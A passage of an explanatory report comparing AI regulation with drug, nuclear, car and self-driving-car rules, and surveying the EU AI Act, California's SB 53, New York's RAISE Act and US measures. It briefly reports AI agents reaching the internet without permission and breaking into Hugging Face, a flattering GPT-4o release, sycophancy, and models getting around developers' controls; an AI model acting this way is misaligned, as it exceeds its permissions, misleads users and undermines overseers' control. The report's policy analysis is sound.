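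Rules that restrict sales could therefore increase them. An estimate like Peltzman's would miss part of this benefit, because people also come to trust the drugs that were good all along. This result is theoretical, and it assumes that the tests are unbiased and that companies can't predict their outcomes.

### Would approval suit frontier AI?

In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, also examines whether governments could use the FDA's system for AI. He defines approval regulation as the power to require a company to experiment with a product before selling it, and the power to use the results to keep it off the market. Both powers depend on conditions that are easier to meet for medicines than for AI.

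| What approval needs | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A definable product | A molecule with a fixed structure | A model that others can cheaply adapt, and that might help to build new models |
| A responsible company | One sponsor that answers for the drug | A developer, plus many firms that deploy or alter its model |
| Harms that can be counted | Liver damage and other well-studied effects | Possible disasters that nobody has seen |
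| Visible development and tests | Registered trials involving hospitals and independent scientists | Training and testing that a company can do in private |

The third row probably shows the most serious problem. If a drug damages the liver of one patient in 1,000, a large trial can detect it. An AI regulator would be trying to prevent events with no record. Carpenter suggests "speculative pathology", in which people and AI systems write detailed scenarios of what could go wrong, much as armies use war games. This would guard against assuming that the worst disaster so far is the worst possible. But people can imagine almost any technology ending the world, so Carpenter adds that a frightening scenario shouldn't automatically lead to the strictest rule.

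The FDA often approves a cancer drug because it shrinks tumours, without waiting to see whether patients live longer. For AI, the equivalent might be how easily testers can get around a model's safeguards, which a regulator could measure before release. However, researchers still argue about how well tumour shrinkage predicts survival, and there is far less evidence that any AI test predicts catastrophes.

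The other problems look more manageable. A regulator would have only a few companies to watch and might be able to detect the training of a frontier model, because it takes so much money, computing power and electricity. Carpenter warns that cheaper methods could change this.

A regulator also can't count on companies to finish their research after approval. Carpenter cites a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. If a government approved an AI model on the condition that its developer monitored certain risks, the government would need a way to penalize a developer that didn't monitor them.

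Carpenter concludes that governments could start with registration and incident reports, learn which harms they can measure, and add approval later if it seems useful. American drug regulation developed in a similar way. A 1906 law let the government remove products already on sale, approval for safety became compulsory in 1938, and proof of effectiveness followed in 1962. *Certified Safe* (2024) supports approval for frontier AI more strongly, but it also recommends that governments do some groundwork first.

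Approval already works for many AI products with a stated use. *Certified Safe* notes that by May 2024 the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI or machine learning. The medicine assistant would fit that system much better than the general-purpose model it is built on.

### Nuclear power

An American company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to build and run a reactor. American plants have operated for roughly 5,000 reactor-years, and the large commercial ones have had one serious core accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979. The accident released little radiation, and researchers have not found convincing evidence that it killed anyone.

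That is an excellent record, but it can't show whether reactors meet the US goal of less than one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years. One accident in 5,000 reactor-years is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 900 to 1 in 200,000. The record also doesn't show how much of the safety came from licensing, since owners have their own reason to prevent accidents that could ruin them.

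The comparison with other fuels is clearer. In 2007 Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in *The Lancet* that coal power in Europe caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, gas about three and nuclear power fewer than 0.1. A terawatt-hour is roughly what 100,000 American homes use in a year. Markandya and Wilkinson attributed most of the coal deaths to air pollution, and calculated those deaths from models of how it spreads and studies of how it affects health.

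Charles Komanoff, an energy analyst, found in 1981 that the real cost of building an American nuclear reactor had more than doubled between 1971 and 1978, and mainly blamed new safety requirements. A 2020 study in *Joule* by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues, however, attributed over half of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, which is meant to hold in radiation after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety regulation explained only part of that increase.

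It is hard to work out from these findings what percentage of the cost is due to regulation, because some supervision is needed to prove to regulators that workers followed the design, and some results from poor management. International comparisons suggest that licensing doesn't have to make costs rise steeply. Jessica Lovering and colleagues reported in 2016 that construction costs rose steeply in the US but fell in South Korea, which also licenses its reactors. South Korea built similar designs repeatedly, while American companies often had to redesign plants during construction, sometimes because the safety rules had changed.

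Critics argue that strict nuclear rules killed people by keeping coal plants running. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution since 1971, assuming fossil fuels would otherwise have supplied the electricity. If regulation prevented even a modest number of reactors from being built, it could have caused many deaths. But utilities also cancelled reactors because interest rates were high and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they expected, so nobody knows how many they would have completed under looser rules.

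Plant closures provide better evidence, because researchers can see what replaced the electricity. The Tennessee Valley Authority shut two nuclear plants over safety concerns in 1985. Edson Severnini (2017) found that its coal plants replaced most of the lost electricity, and that average birth weight fell by about 134 grams in the places where pollution rose most. Stephen Jarvis and colleagues estimated in 2019 that Germany's nuclear phase-out caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year. Both studies show that shutting down a reactor can be more dangerous than running it, but they provide less evidence about the rules for building new ones.

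People on both sides of the AI debate use this history. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen blamed precautionary thinking for holding back nuclear power and argued that slowing AI would cause deaths. Supporters of AI regulation point to the safety record. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes proposals for an AI regulator modelled partly on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, with its own technical experts and the power to inspect systems during development and use. It also covers proposals based on nuclear insurance and incident reporting, and finds researchers in this area fairly optimistic.

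Both sides have a point about different parts of the same system. A government could copy the inspections and incident reports without changing its requirements halfway through a project. It is harder to say what people would use in place of AI if rules held it back, as they used coal in place of nuclear power.

### Cars

Under a 1966 law, American carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal standards, rather than seeking approval before selling a new model. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test the cars and order recalls.

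Charles Kahane of NHTSA estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety technologies had saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. Seat belts accounted for more than half. For each technology, Kahane used crash data to estimate how much it reduced the risk of death, for example by comparing cars built just before and just after a manufacturer introduced it. He then calculated how many more people would have died in actual crashes without it.

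The total overestimates what the standards achieved because it includes equipment that manufacturers had already installed voluntarily. Seat belts also save more lives when states require people to wear them.

Peltzman was sceptical about these rules too, and argued in 1975 that drivers who felt safer took more risks, which cancelled out the benefit. Later evidence mostly contradicts this. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) compared states that had passed seat belt laws in different years and found no significant sign that belted drivers became more reckless, although belts saved fewer lives than NHTSA had claimed.

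Standards can also be wrong at first. Early airbags inflated so forcefully that they killed about 290 people, many of them children, in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008. NHTSA changed its rules in 1997 to allow gentler airbags, and most of the deaths occurred in older cars. Kahane estimates that frontal airbags had saved about 43,000 lives by 2012. Investigators could spot the problem because fatal crashes are well recorded, and NHTSA could correct it without abandoning airbags.

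### Self-driving cars

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), RAND's Nidhi Kalra and David Groves simulated 500 possible futures to compare allowing self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Over about 15 years, allowing them earlier saved more lives in nearly all the futures, sometimes hundreds of thousands more. Over about 30 years, it saved more lives in every future, often more than half a million more.

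The result follows from assuming that people who can't buy a self-driving car keep driving themselves, and that the cars improve faster once they are on the road. The simulations are therefore a poor guide to a technology that replaces something safe, or one whose first serious failure would be a catastrophe.

The policy also depends on someone establishing that the cars are 10% safer. If they are, the difference would take around 25 billion miles to show up clearly in deaths. Injuries are much more common, so a 10% reduction in injury crashes would show up after about 70 million miles, using the rate for human drivers implied by figures from the robotaxi company Waymo.

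On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. STPA is designed to find hazards like this one, in which an action that is usually safe, such as pulling over after a crash, becomes dangerous.

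Cruise staff didn't tell California officials about the dragging when they met the next day. They played a video of it, but a poor internet connection may have kept the officials from seeing all of it. On 24 October the state suspended Cruise's permits. The company stopped all its driverless services and recalled 950 cars to change their software, and its chief executive left. In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that December.

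Carmakers certify their own cars under federal law, but California also requires permits for driverless services. The permit system didn't prevent the Cruise accident, but it let the state stop the company's cars 22 days later, while the criminal case took more than a year. Cruise's failure to be open about the accident also shows why regulators need their own access to crash data.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has a far better record. In September 2026 it reported that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. It calculated that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The figures imply about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,026.

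Waymo itself compares its cars with human drivers, and the result depends on choosing a fair group of drivers. The company publishes its data and methods. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* describes a peer-reviewed study of the company's first 56 million miles that found 85% fewer serious injuries than with human drivers. A moderate error in the human crash rate wouldn't remove a difference that large. Deaths are still too rare to support a firm conclusion about them.

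Self-driving cars with a good average safety record can still fail in particular situations. In December 2023 two Waymo cars hit the same badly towed pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other, because both ran the same software. Waymo recalled 444 cars to correct the fault. It issued further recalls after one car hit a telephone pole and others hit gates and chains, and another in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. These recalls were software updates, which are quick to install, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that cars kept passing stopped buses after an update that was supposed to fix the problem.

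### When acting first pays

Advance rules are worth most when the harm is severe and nobody can undo it. Thalidomide's maker couldn't reverse the birth defects the drug caused, whereas a robotaxi company can correct its software overnight. Whether a developer can withdraw an AI model depends on how the model was released. The developer can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o, but not one that thousands of people have downloaded.

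How quickly evidence arrives also matters. Waymo's cars produce enough data on injuries for regulators to allow a small service, check the results and then let it grow. Evidence about nuclear meltdowns arrives far too slowly for that. Among AI failures, wrong answers about medicines are more like injury crashes, while AI-assisted biological attacks are more like meltdowns.

The harm done by delay depends on what people use in the meantime. Strict rules for reactors looked much worse once researchers counted the deaths from coal, and Kalra and Groves favoured introducing self-driving cars early because human drivers kill so many people. For the medicine assistant, the alternative may be the instructions on the packet, a pharmacist or a general chatbot that nobody has tested for the purpose.

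Suppose, as a made-up example, that patients would ask the assistant 100,000 questions during a year of approval tests. It would give unsafe answers to 1% of them, and a general chatbot to 5%. If all the patients used the chatbot instead, the delay would lead to 4,000 more unsafe answers. If they asked a pharmacist who gave unsafe answers 0.1% of the time, the delay would prevent 900. A regulator that tests specialised medical products but ignores general chatbots could therefore make patients less safe.

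If a rule delays a frontier model because of its most dangerous abilities, people can usually keep using the previous model. That is more like taking last year's medicine than burning coal in place of nuclear power. The delay could still do harm if the new model would have helped researchers cure a disease or fix security holes before criminals found them. But the most dangerous abilities could also cause irreversible harm, and useful evidence about them may come only from a disaster. The case for acting before harm occurs is therefore strongest where Carpenter's conditions for approval are hardest to meet.

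## What do present laws require in advance, and can they cover such different systems?

Present laws require some AI developers to look for dangers, test for them and describe their safeguards before release, but very few require developers to get a regulator's permission. Lawmakers have dealt with the variety of AI systems by covering only certain uses, models or sectors, which leaves several well-known failures uncovered.

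### A chatbot, a car and a hiring tool

| | Chatbot | Self-driving car | Hiring tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical failure | Gives wrong advice that sounds right | Misses a pedestrian | Ranks qualified women below men |
| Who gets hurt | A user who acts on the advice | Anyone on the road | Applicants who may not know the tool exists |
| When people notice | Perhaps never | At once | After someone compares thousands of applications |
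| What would put it right | Correct the answer, if nobody has acted on it | Nothing, for the person hit | Reconsider the applications |

A rule that suits one of these systems can be useless or harmful for another. A law requiring a person to approve everything an AI system does would be reasonable for the hiring tool, because a recruiter has days to check a ranking. A car has to brake within a fraction of a second, which leaves no time for approval. A chatbot with a million conversations a day would need more than 2,000 full-time reviewers, even at one minute per conversation. A duty to switch off a faulty system at once would be harmless for a hiring tool but could kill people in a car on a motorway.

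Lawmakers could avoid these absurdities by requiring only "reasonable safety", but then developers wouldn't know what to do and inspectors wouldn't know what to check. Critics of general AI laws can therefore point to a real dilemma, since a precise rule will be too strict for some systems and too lax for others, and a rule vague enough to fit them all may change nothing. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from AEI, a free-market think tank in Washington, adds that existing risk rules were designed for older data-analysis systems and suit language models badly, and recommends rules for specific applications.

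Shavell's model supports the critics where a regulator can't see how systems differ. But cars and hiring tools are obviously different, so lawmakers can write separate rules for each.

When the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed its AI law in 2021, its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) compared a voluntary label, separate laws for each sector, binding rules for high-risk uses, and binding rules for all AI. The Commission chose binding rules for high-risk uses, with voluntary codes for everything else. Industry mostly agreed with limiting the rules this way, while citizens and campaign groups were more likely to object.

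### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The resulting AI Act became law in 2024. It sets four levels of regulation, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, and leaves most AI systems almost unregulated. Some systems in between are subject only to transparency rules, such as a requirement to tell people that they are talking to a machine. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to make up 5% to 15% of AI applications.

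A system can be high-risk because the Act lists its use, such as scoring exams, sorting job applications or deciding who can get a loan. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as a surgical robot.

The chatbot, the car and the hiring tool therefore fall under different rules. The hiring tool is on the high-risk list. The car stays under EU vehicle law, into which officials are supposed to write matching requirements for AI. The chatbot usually isn't high-risk, because classification depends on the intended purpose the developer specifies, as the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* explains.

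### Article 9, step by step

The Act's version of a hazard analysis is a "risk management system", which the European Commission's *Article 9* page sets out in full. The developer of a hiring tool would have to do the following:

1. **Identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of normal use.** The tool learned from past hiring decisions, so it may favour men for jobs that men used to get.
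2. **Estimate the risks in normal use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse".** The instructions may describe the ranking as a guide, but a busy recruiter might reject everyone below the top 20 unread.
3. **Look for other risks in data collected after launch.** Customers' records might show that the tool marks down people who took time off to care for a relative.
4. **Take measures against the risks.** The developer should remove them through design as far as is technically feasible, add safeguards against what remains, and give customers information and, where appropriate, training.

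The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as any use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, whether or not it is malicious. A developer can't meet this duty just by telling recruiters to read every application. It has to consider what recruiters will actually do. Boeing had to make the same kind of judgement about pilots and got it wrong.

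Step 4 refers only to the risks found in step 1, which concern normal use, but a later paragraph requires developers to reduce all the risks they have identified and evaluated, which would include risks from misuse. The broader reading makes more sense, since there would be little point in evaluating the risks of misuse and then ignoring them.

The risk that remains from each hazard after these measures must be acceptable, and so must the total, but the Act sets no numerical limit for either. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting the Act's key terms using ALARP, the industrial safety principle that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable. Under ALARP, a developer would have to pay for a €20,000 check that halved the number of unfair rejections, but not for a €5 million check that might prevent one unfair rejection in ten years.

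Developers must also test the system before selling it, against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" they have set in advance. A company that chose its threshold after running the tests would break this rule. Levy and Perl's proposal is stricter, because a public authority would set the threshold. Under the Act, most developers of systems on the list judge their own compliance, and only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need an outside assessor.

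Foreseeability also decides the scope of the EU's newest ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A company may not sell a system designed to make such material. It also may not sell an image generator that does so as a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards. A regulator can enforce these conditions of sale without waiting for a victim to sue.

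### Sixteen more months

Article 9 doesn't bind anyone yet. Developers of listed high-risk systems were due to comply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that summer. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) press release records 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

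Under an amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the duties start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers said they chose these dates because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Standards matter because Article 9 sets goals for developers but includes little about how to meet them. The law presumes that a company complies if it follows an official standard. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, shows that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

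The amendment also exempts existing products for longer. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling it without meeting the high-risk duties unless it significantly changes the design. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The exemption saves companies from having to rebuild old products, but it also gives them a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid large changes, including some that would make the product safer.

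Other changes partly address criticism of general rules. AI that only improves convenience or performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. This would normally exempt software that sends lifts to busy floors, but not software that stops the doors closing on someone. Machinery now falls under its own law instead of the Act's main regime, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that law by August 2028. Toys, lifts and medical devices stay in the main regime, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

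### What the EU rules might cost

In 2021 the European Commission estimated that complying would cost between €100 million and €500 million in total by 2025, or up to 4% to 5% of investment in high-risk AI. Checking compliance could add another 2% to 5%. *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* lists costs per application of €6,000 to €7,000 (one-off), €5,000 to €8,000 (recurring), and €3,000 to €7,500 (verification). It also includes a negative opinion from the EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the quality of such assessments.

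Critics objected most to the Commission leaving quality management systems out of its cost estimate. Developers of high-risk AI also need such a system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, record-keeping and correcting faults. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, put the total cost at up to €400,000 for a small business with one high-risk product. Commission staff replied that most companies making AI already had such a system, so counting it would be misleading, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021).

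CEPS (2021), the Brussels think tank that produced the original numbers, estimated that a quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up from scratch and €71,400 a year to maintain. It rightly stressed that only a company without one would pay the full amount. A maker of medical scanners already has these procedures, but a start-up with a single hiring tool probably doesn't. For the start-up, setting up the system would cost roughly 30 to 50 times as much as the one-off €6,000 to €7,000. The 2026 amendment addresses this by letting all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified version.

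These are all forecasts, and nobody can check them against experience until the duties apply.

The amendment has critics on both sides. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), written about the Commission's proposal before the final vote, argues that nobody had fully assessed its effects, that it could weaken safeguards for fundamental rights and that its estimates of savings were one-sided. Raposo is right that Article 9 is almost untouched, so it will be as demanding in 2027 as it was in 2025. But the delay is also a real drawback, because employers and banks can keep using untested systems in the meantime. Lawmakers had little choice but to allow some delay once the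 standards were late, though they could have kept a few duties that don't depend on detailed standards, such as writing down the known risks.

### Rules for the most capable models

The EU regulates general-purpose models separately, whatever people use them for. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The definition of this term in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* includes "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, security, rights or society that could spread widely through the products built on a model. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* page describes this threshold as under review.

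Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the systemic risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to analyse four risks for every such model: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must set a limit in advance on the risk they will accept, test the model, and go ahead only if the risk is within that limit. They also send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time they release it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed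 only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show in some other way that they meet them.

California took a narrower approach in SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It mainly covers developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risk, what they do when a model crosses one of their thresholds, whether outsiders check the work, and how they protect the model from theft. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment.

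SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have helped with weapons of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's control. A chatbot that gave bad advice to thousands of patients one at a time would fall outside this definition.

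As amended, New York's RAISE Act closely follows the text of California's law. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that dropped this ban. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

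| | EU duties and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of model | Over 10^25 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| What to analyse | Systemic risks, including four named in the code | Catastrophic risks, including from use inside the company | Much the same as California |
| What to publish | Summaries where necessary, under the code | The framework and a summary for each new model | Much the same as California |
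| What to do before release | Evaluate the model and reduce the risks; under the code, stay within a limit set in advance | Follow the published framework | Follow the published framework |
| Who must agree to the release | Nobody outside the company | Nobody outside the company | Nobody outside the company |

California's approach depends heavily on how good a company's own framework is. A company that promises very little can easily keep its promises, and the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company the main duties cover. But publishing the framework gives investors, customers and courts commitments they can hold the company to. If OpenAI's framework had stated that staff would stop any evaluation in which agents reached the internet without permission, the decision to continue in June 2026 would have breached its published rules.

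### Medical software that keeps changing

The US has no general AI law like the EU's, but some sectors have strict rules that already cover AI. The FDA sorts medical devices, including software, into three classes by risk. Makers of most low-risk devices don't need permission to sell them. Makers of medium-risk devices usually have to show that a new device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market, and makers of the highest-risk devices normally need clinical evidence.

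This system was poorly suited to software that learns from new data, because each round of training could require another application. In 2022 Congress allowed companies to submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. In the plan, the company describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will make and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks.

Suppose a company sells software that detects skin cancer in photographs, and wants to retrain it each year on photographs from new cameras. The plan might require testing each new version on 2,000 photographs that weren't used to train it, and allow an update only if the software still detects at least 95% of cancers. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another application. A change outside the plan, such as detecting a different disease, generally needs a new review if it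 could significantly affect safety.

This is one of the best existing ways to regulate products that change after approval, because the regulator approves the test as well as the product. It suits changes a company can describe in advance. The developer of the medicine assistant could probably use it for new labels or new brands of painkiller, but would find it much harder to write a convincing plan for replacing the underlying language model with one that doesn't exist yet.

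As in the EU, coverage depends on what the product is for. The FDA would probably treat an assistant sold for choosing doses as a medical device. It has not treated general chatbots as medical devices merely because patients ask them about medicine. Congress also excluded from this category some software that advises doctors, provided they can check the basis of its recommendations themselves.

### The White House Accord

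In September 2026 President Trump and leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

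The auditors will therefore be in place a month before the standards. They can use that month to learn how each company works, but to audit a company they need something to measure it against.

The Accord also leaves companies to hire their own auditors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written in July about earlier proposals, compares such arrangements to credit-rating agencies. Those agencies were paid by the firms whose debt they rated, and their mistakes contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. The article proposes funding the safety standards entirely from outside the industry. It also warns that outside testers currently see only what each company allows, usually under a confidentiality agreement, and that no settled method exists for assessing frontier models.

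Checking a company's controls is different from testing each model. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed that companies submit frontier models for up to 30 days of testing before release. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of selling the model in the US. That would be a form of approval, although an industry-funded body would carry it out. The Accord could prepare for binding ex ante regulation by creating auditors who know how these companies work, though it isn't binding itself.

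### Do the replies to the objection work?

Lawmakers mainly answer the objection that AI systems vary too much by regulating the process instead of the result. Article 9 requires developers of both exam-scoring and robot-surgery systems to search for hazards, reduce them and test against a threshold that suits the system's purpose. This avoids the absurd results of setting one error rate for both, and hazard analysis has worked on systems as different as an X-ray robot and a hiking guide.

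A company can still follow the process badly. Two makers of hiring tools could choose very different thresholds and both call the remaining risk acceptable. Inspectors can easily check whether a risk file exists, but they need expertise in recruitment to judge its quality. Standards for particular uses would reduce this problem, so their absence matters more than it might seem. A general law can supply the common procedure, but somebody still has to write the specific rules AEI calls for.

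Aviation shows that the same procedure can lead to very different limits. American airlines need an operating certificate and a safety management system, and their captains normally need 1,500 hours of flying experience. A private pilot can qualify after 40 hours and needs neither the certificate nor the management system. FAA guidance for small aircraft allows a catastrophic equipment failure about once in a million flight hours on a light single-engine plane, compared with once in a billion on an airliner.

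The FAA worked out the lower standard for small planes in much the same way as British regulators worked out Concorde's. It started with about one fatal accident per 10,000 hours of flying in poor visibility, attributed a tenth of those accidents to aircraft systems, and divided the result among ten possible failures. The permitted failure rate was 1,000 times the rate allowed for airliners. Applying the airliner limit to small planes could have made them more dangerous by making helpful new instruments too expensive for their owners.

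The comparison with aviation has limits. Inspectors can weigh an aircraft and count its engines, but the EU's categories for AI systems depend on the purpose the developer states. Aviation regulators also focus mostly on crashes, while AI systems can cause harms as different as a thousand unfair job rejections and one poisoned patient. Nobody has an agreed way to compare these harms, so a regulator can't simply adjust a single number for each kind of system.

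AI systems also differ less than the objection implies. Hundreds of products may run on the same model, and a tendency to flatter users or invent facts can appear in all of them. If 500 companies each spent €20,000 testing their products for sycophancy, they would spend €10 million in total, mostly on rediscovering the same fault. The model's developer could instead test for it once and share the result.

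The same fault can do very different amounts of harm in different products. A model that agrees too readily with users might be a mild nuisance in a travel planner but dangerous in a medicine assistant. The model's developer can find the fault, but each product's developer has to work out what it could do to that product's users. It therefore makes sense to regulate both, as long as they share information with each other.

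The 2026 amendment will make some of this information compulsory once the high-risk duties start to apply, in December 2027 at the earliest. If a company turns someone else's general system into a high-risk one, the original developer must tell it about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it the access it needs for testing. Regulators will then be able to fine developers that don't. However, the duty does not apply if the original developer has clearly specified that its system may not be turned into a high-risk one. Developers could add this restriction to every contract, and companies that ignored it would not receive the warning. A separate rule still requires a company that supplies a model for a high-risk product to agree in writing on what information it will provide.

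### Systems that fall between the laws

False citations, the best-documented AI failure in court filings, are still largely outside these laws. The EU's high-risk list covers tools that help judges research and interpret the law, but not the same tools when lawyers use them. That exclusion may be reasonable for lawyers, who already have a duty to check their citations, but it is less reasonable for people who represent themselves and have no legal training.

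Present laws leave a more serious gap around general chatbots that answer medical questions. In both the EU and the US, a company that builds a specialised medical assistant can expect more regulation than one whose general chatbot answers the same questions. Regulators in both places can disregard a disclaimer if the company advertises its chatbot for medical use. But if patients start using a general chatbot for medical questions on their own, its actual use no longer matches the purpose its developer stated. Regulators could close part of the gap by considering how people use a product as well as how its developer describes it.

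Most of the rules for frontier models also don't apply to companion chatbots from small companies, because their makers may never train a large model and a suicide is far below California's threshold for a catastrophe. Since January 2026, a separate California law, SB 243, has required companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. This narrow rule addresses a known failure that a general duty to manage catastrophic risk would not have covered.

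A company that retrains somebody else's model can also change its behaviour without taking on the duties of a model developer. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that such a company takes on those duties only in exceptional cases. Under the Commission's guidelines, the main test is whether the retraining used more than a third of the original computing power. This exemption spares thousands of small firms from rules meant for large developers such as OpenAI. But retraining on a small set of bad examples can cause emergent misalignment while using only a tiny fraction of the original computing power. Requiring companies to repeat a few basic safety tests after retraining would cost much less than full regulation and could catch some of these cases.

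Finally, the EU's rules don't clearly cover models that only their developers use. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Act can still apply to internal use, however. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) limits the exception for purely internal processes to models without systemic risk, and developers must also consider risks that arise during development. The Act's coverage of agents like those that broke into Hugging Face could therefore depend on whether their model was already on the market, even though the damage to the company would have been the same. California's law is clearer because it requires large developers' frameworks to cover catastrophic risks from models they use internally, including the risk that a model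 gets around the developer's controls.

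## If AI failures cannot be predicted, what can a rule require?

A safety rule can require precautions without naming the exact failure they guard against. It can require a developer to limit what an AI system can reach, release it in stages, monitor it and stop it when something looks wrong. It can also require developers to report failures of control that hurt nobody, which few current laws require.

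People who call AI failures unpredictable make three different claims. Some say nobody can list unknown risks in advance, some say new abilities appear without warning as models grow, and some say accidents are inevitable in any system that is complex and fast enough.

### The man with the red flag

To manage a harm in advance, someone has to define it, detect it and design a remedy that works, rarely misfires and costs less than the damage. AEI's *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024) argues that not every harm from language models can be managed this way, because customers use the models in so many ways. At best, developers will manage the risks they have already encountered, such as bias and inaccuracy.

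Rules based on familiar risks can also miss the real danger. AEI's *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024) gives the example of the nineteenth-century rule that required a man with a red flag to walk in front of a motor car. Regulators knew about runaway horses, so they treated the car as a kind of horse. The rule took away the car's main advantage, speed, and led the public to rely on the flag instead of learning to live with faster traffic.

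Britain's red flag law supports the argument less well than it seems to. Parliament passed it in 1865 for heavy steam engines, two decades before Karl Benz patented a petrol car, so it is mainly an example of an old rule that outlived its purpose. Speed also turned out to be a real danger of cars, which is why governments still limit it. Regulators had identified the risk correctly, but the flag was an absurdly burdensome remedy.

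A list of risks should include the known ones even though it cannot include the unknown ones. Known failures can persist, and lawyers were still filing invented citations more than three years after the first fines. AEI argues more persuasively that a list can create false security, because a company that has dealt with every listed risk may stop looking for others. A rule can reduce this problem by requiring developers to keep looking, as Article 9 of the EU's AI Act will when its duties begin. AEI also accepts that governments should sometimes block a release under deep uncertainty, when it is no longer prudent to wait and learn, but it gives no test for when this applies.

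### Abilities that seem to come from nowhere

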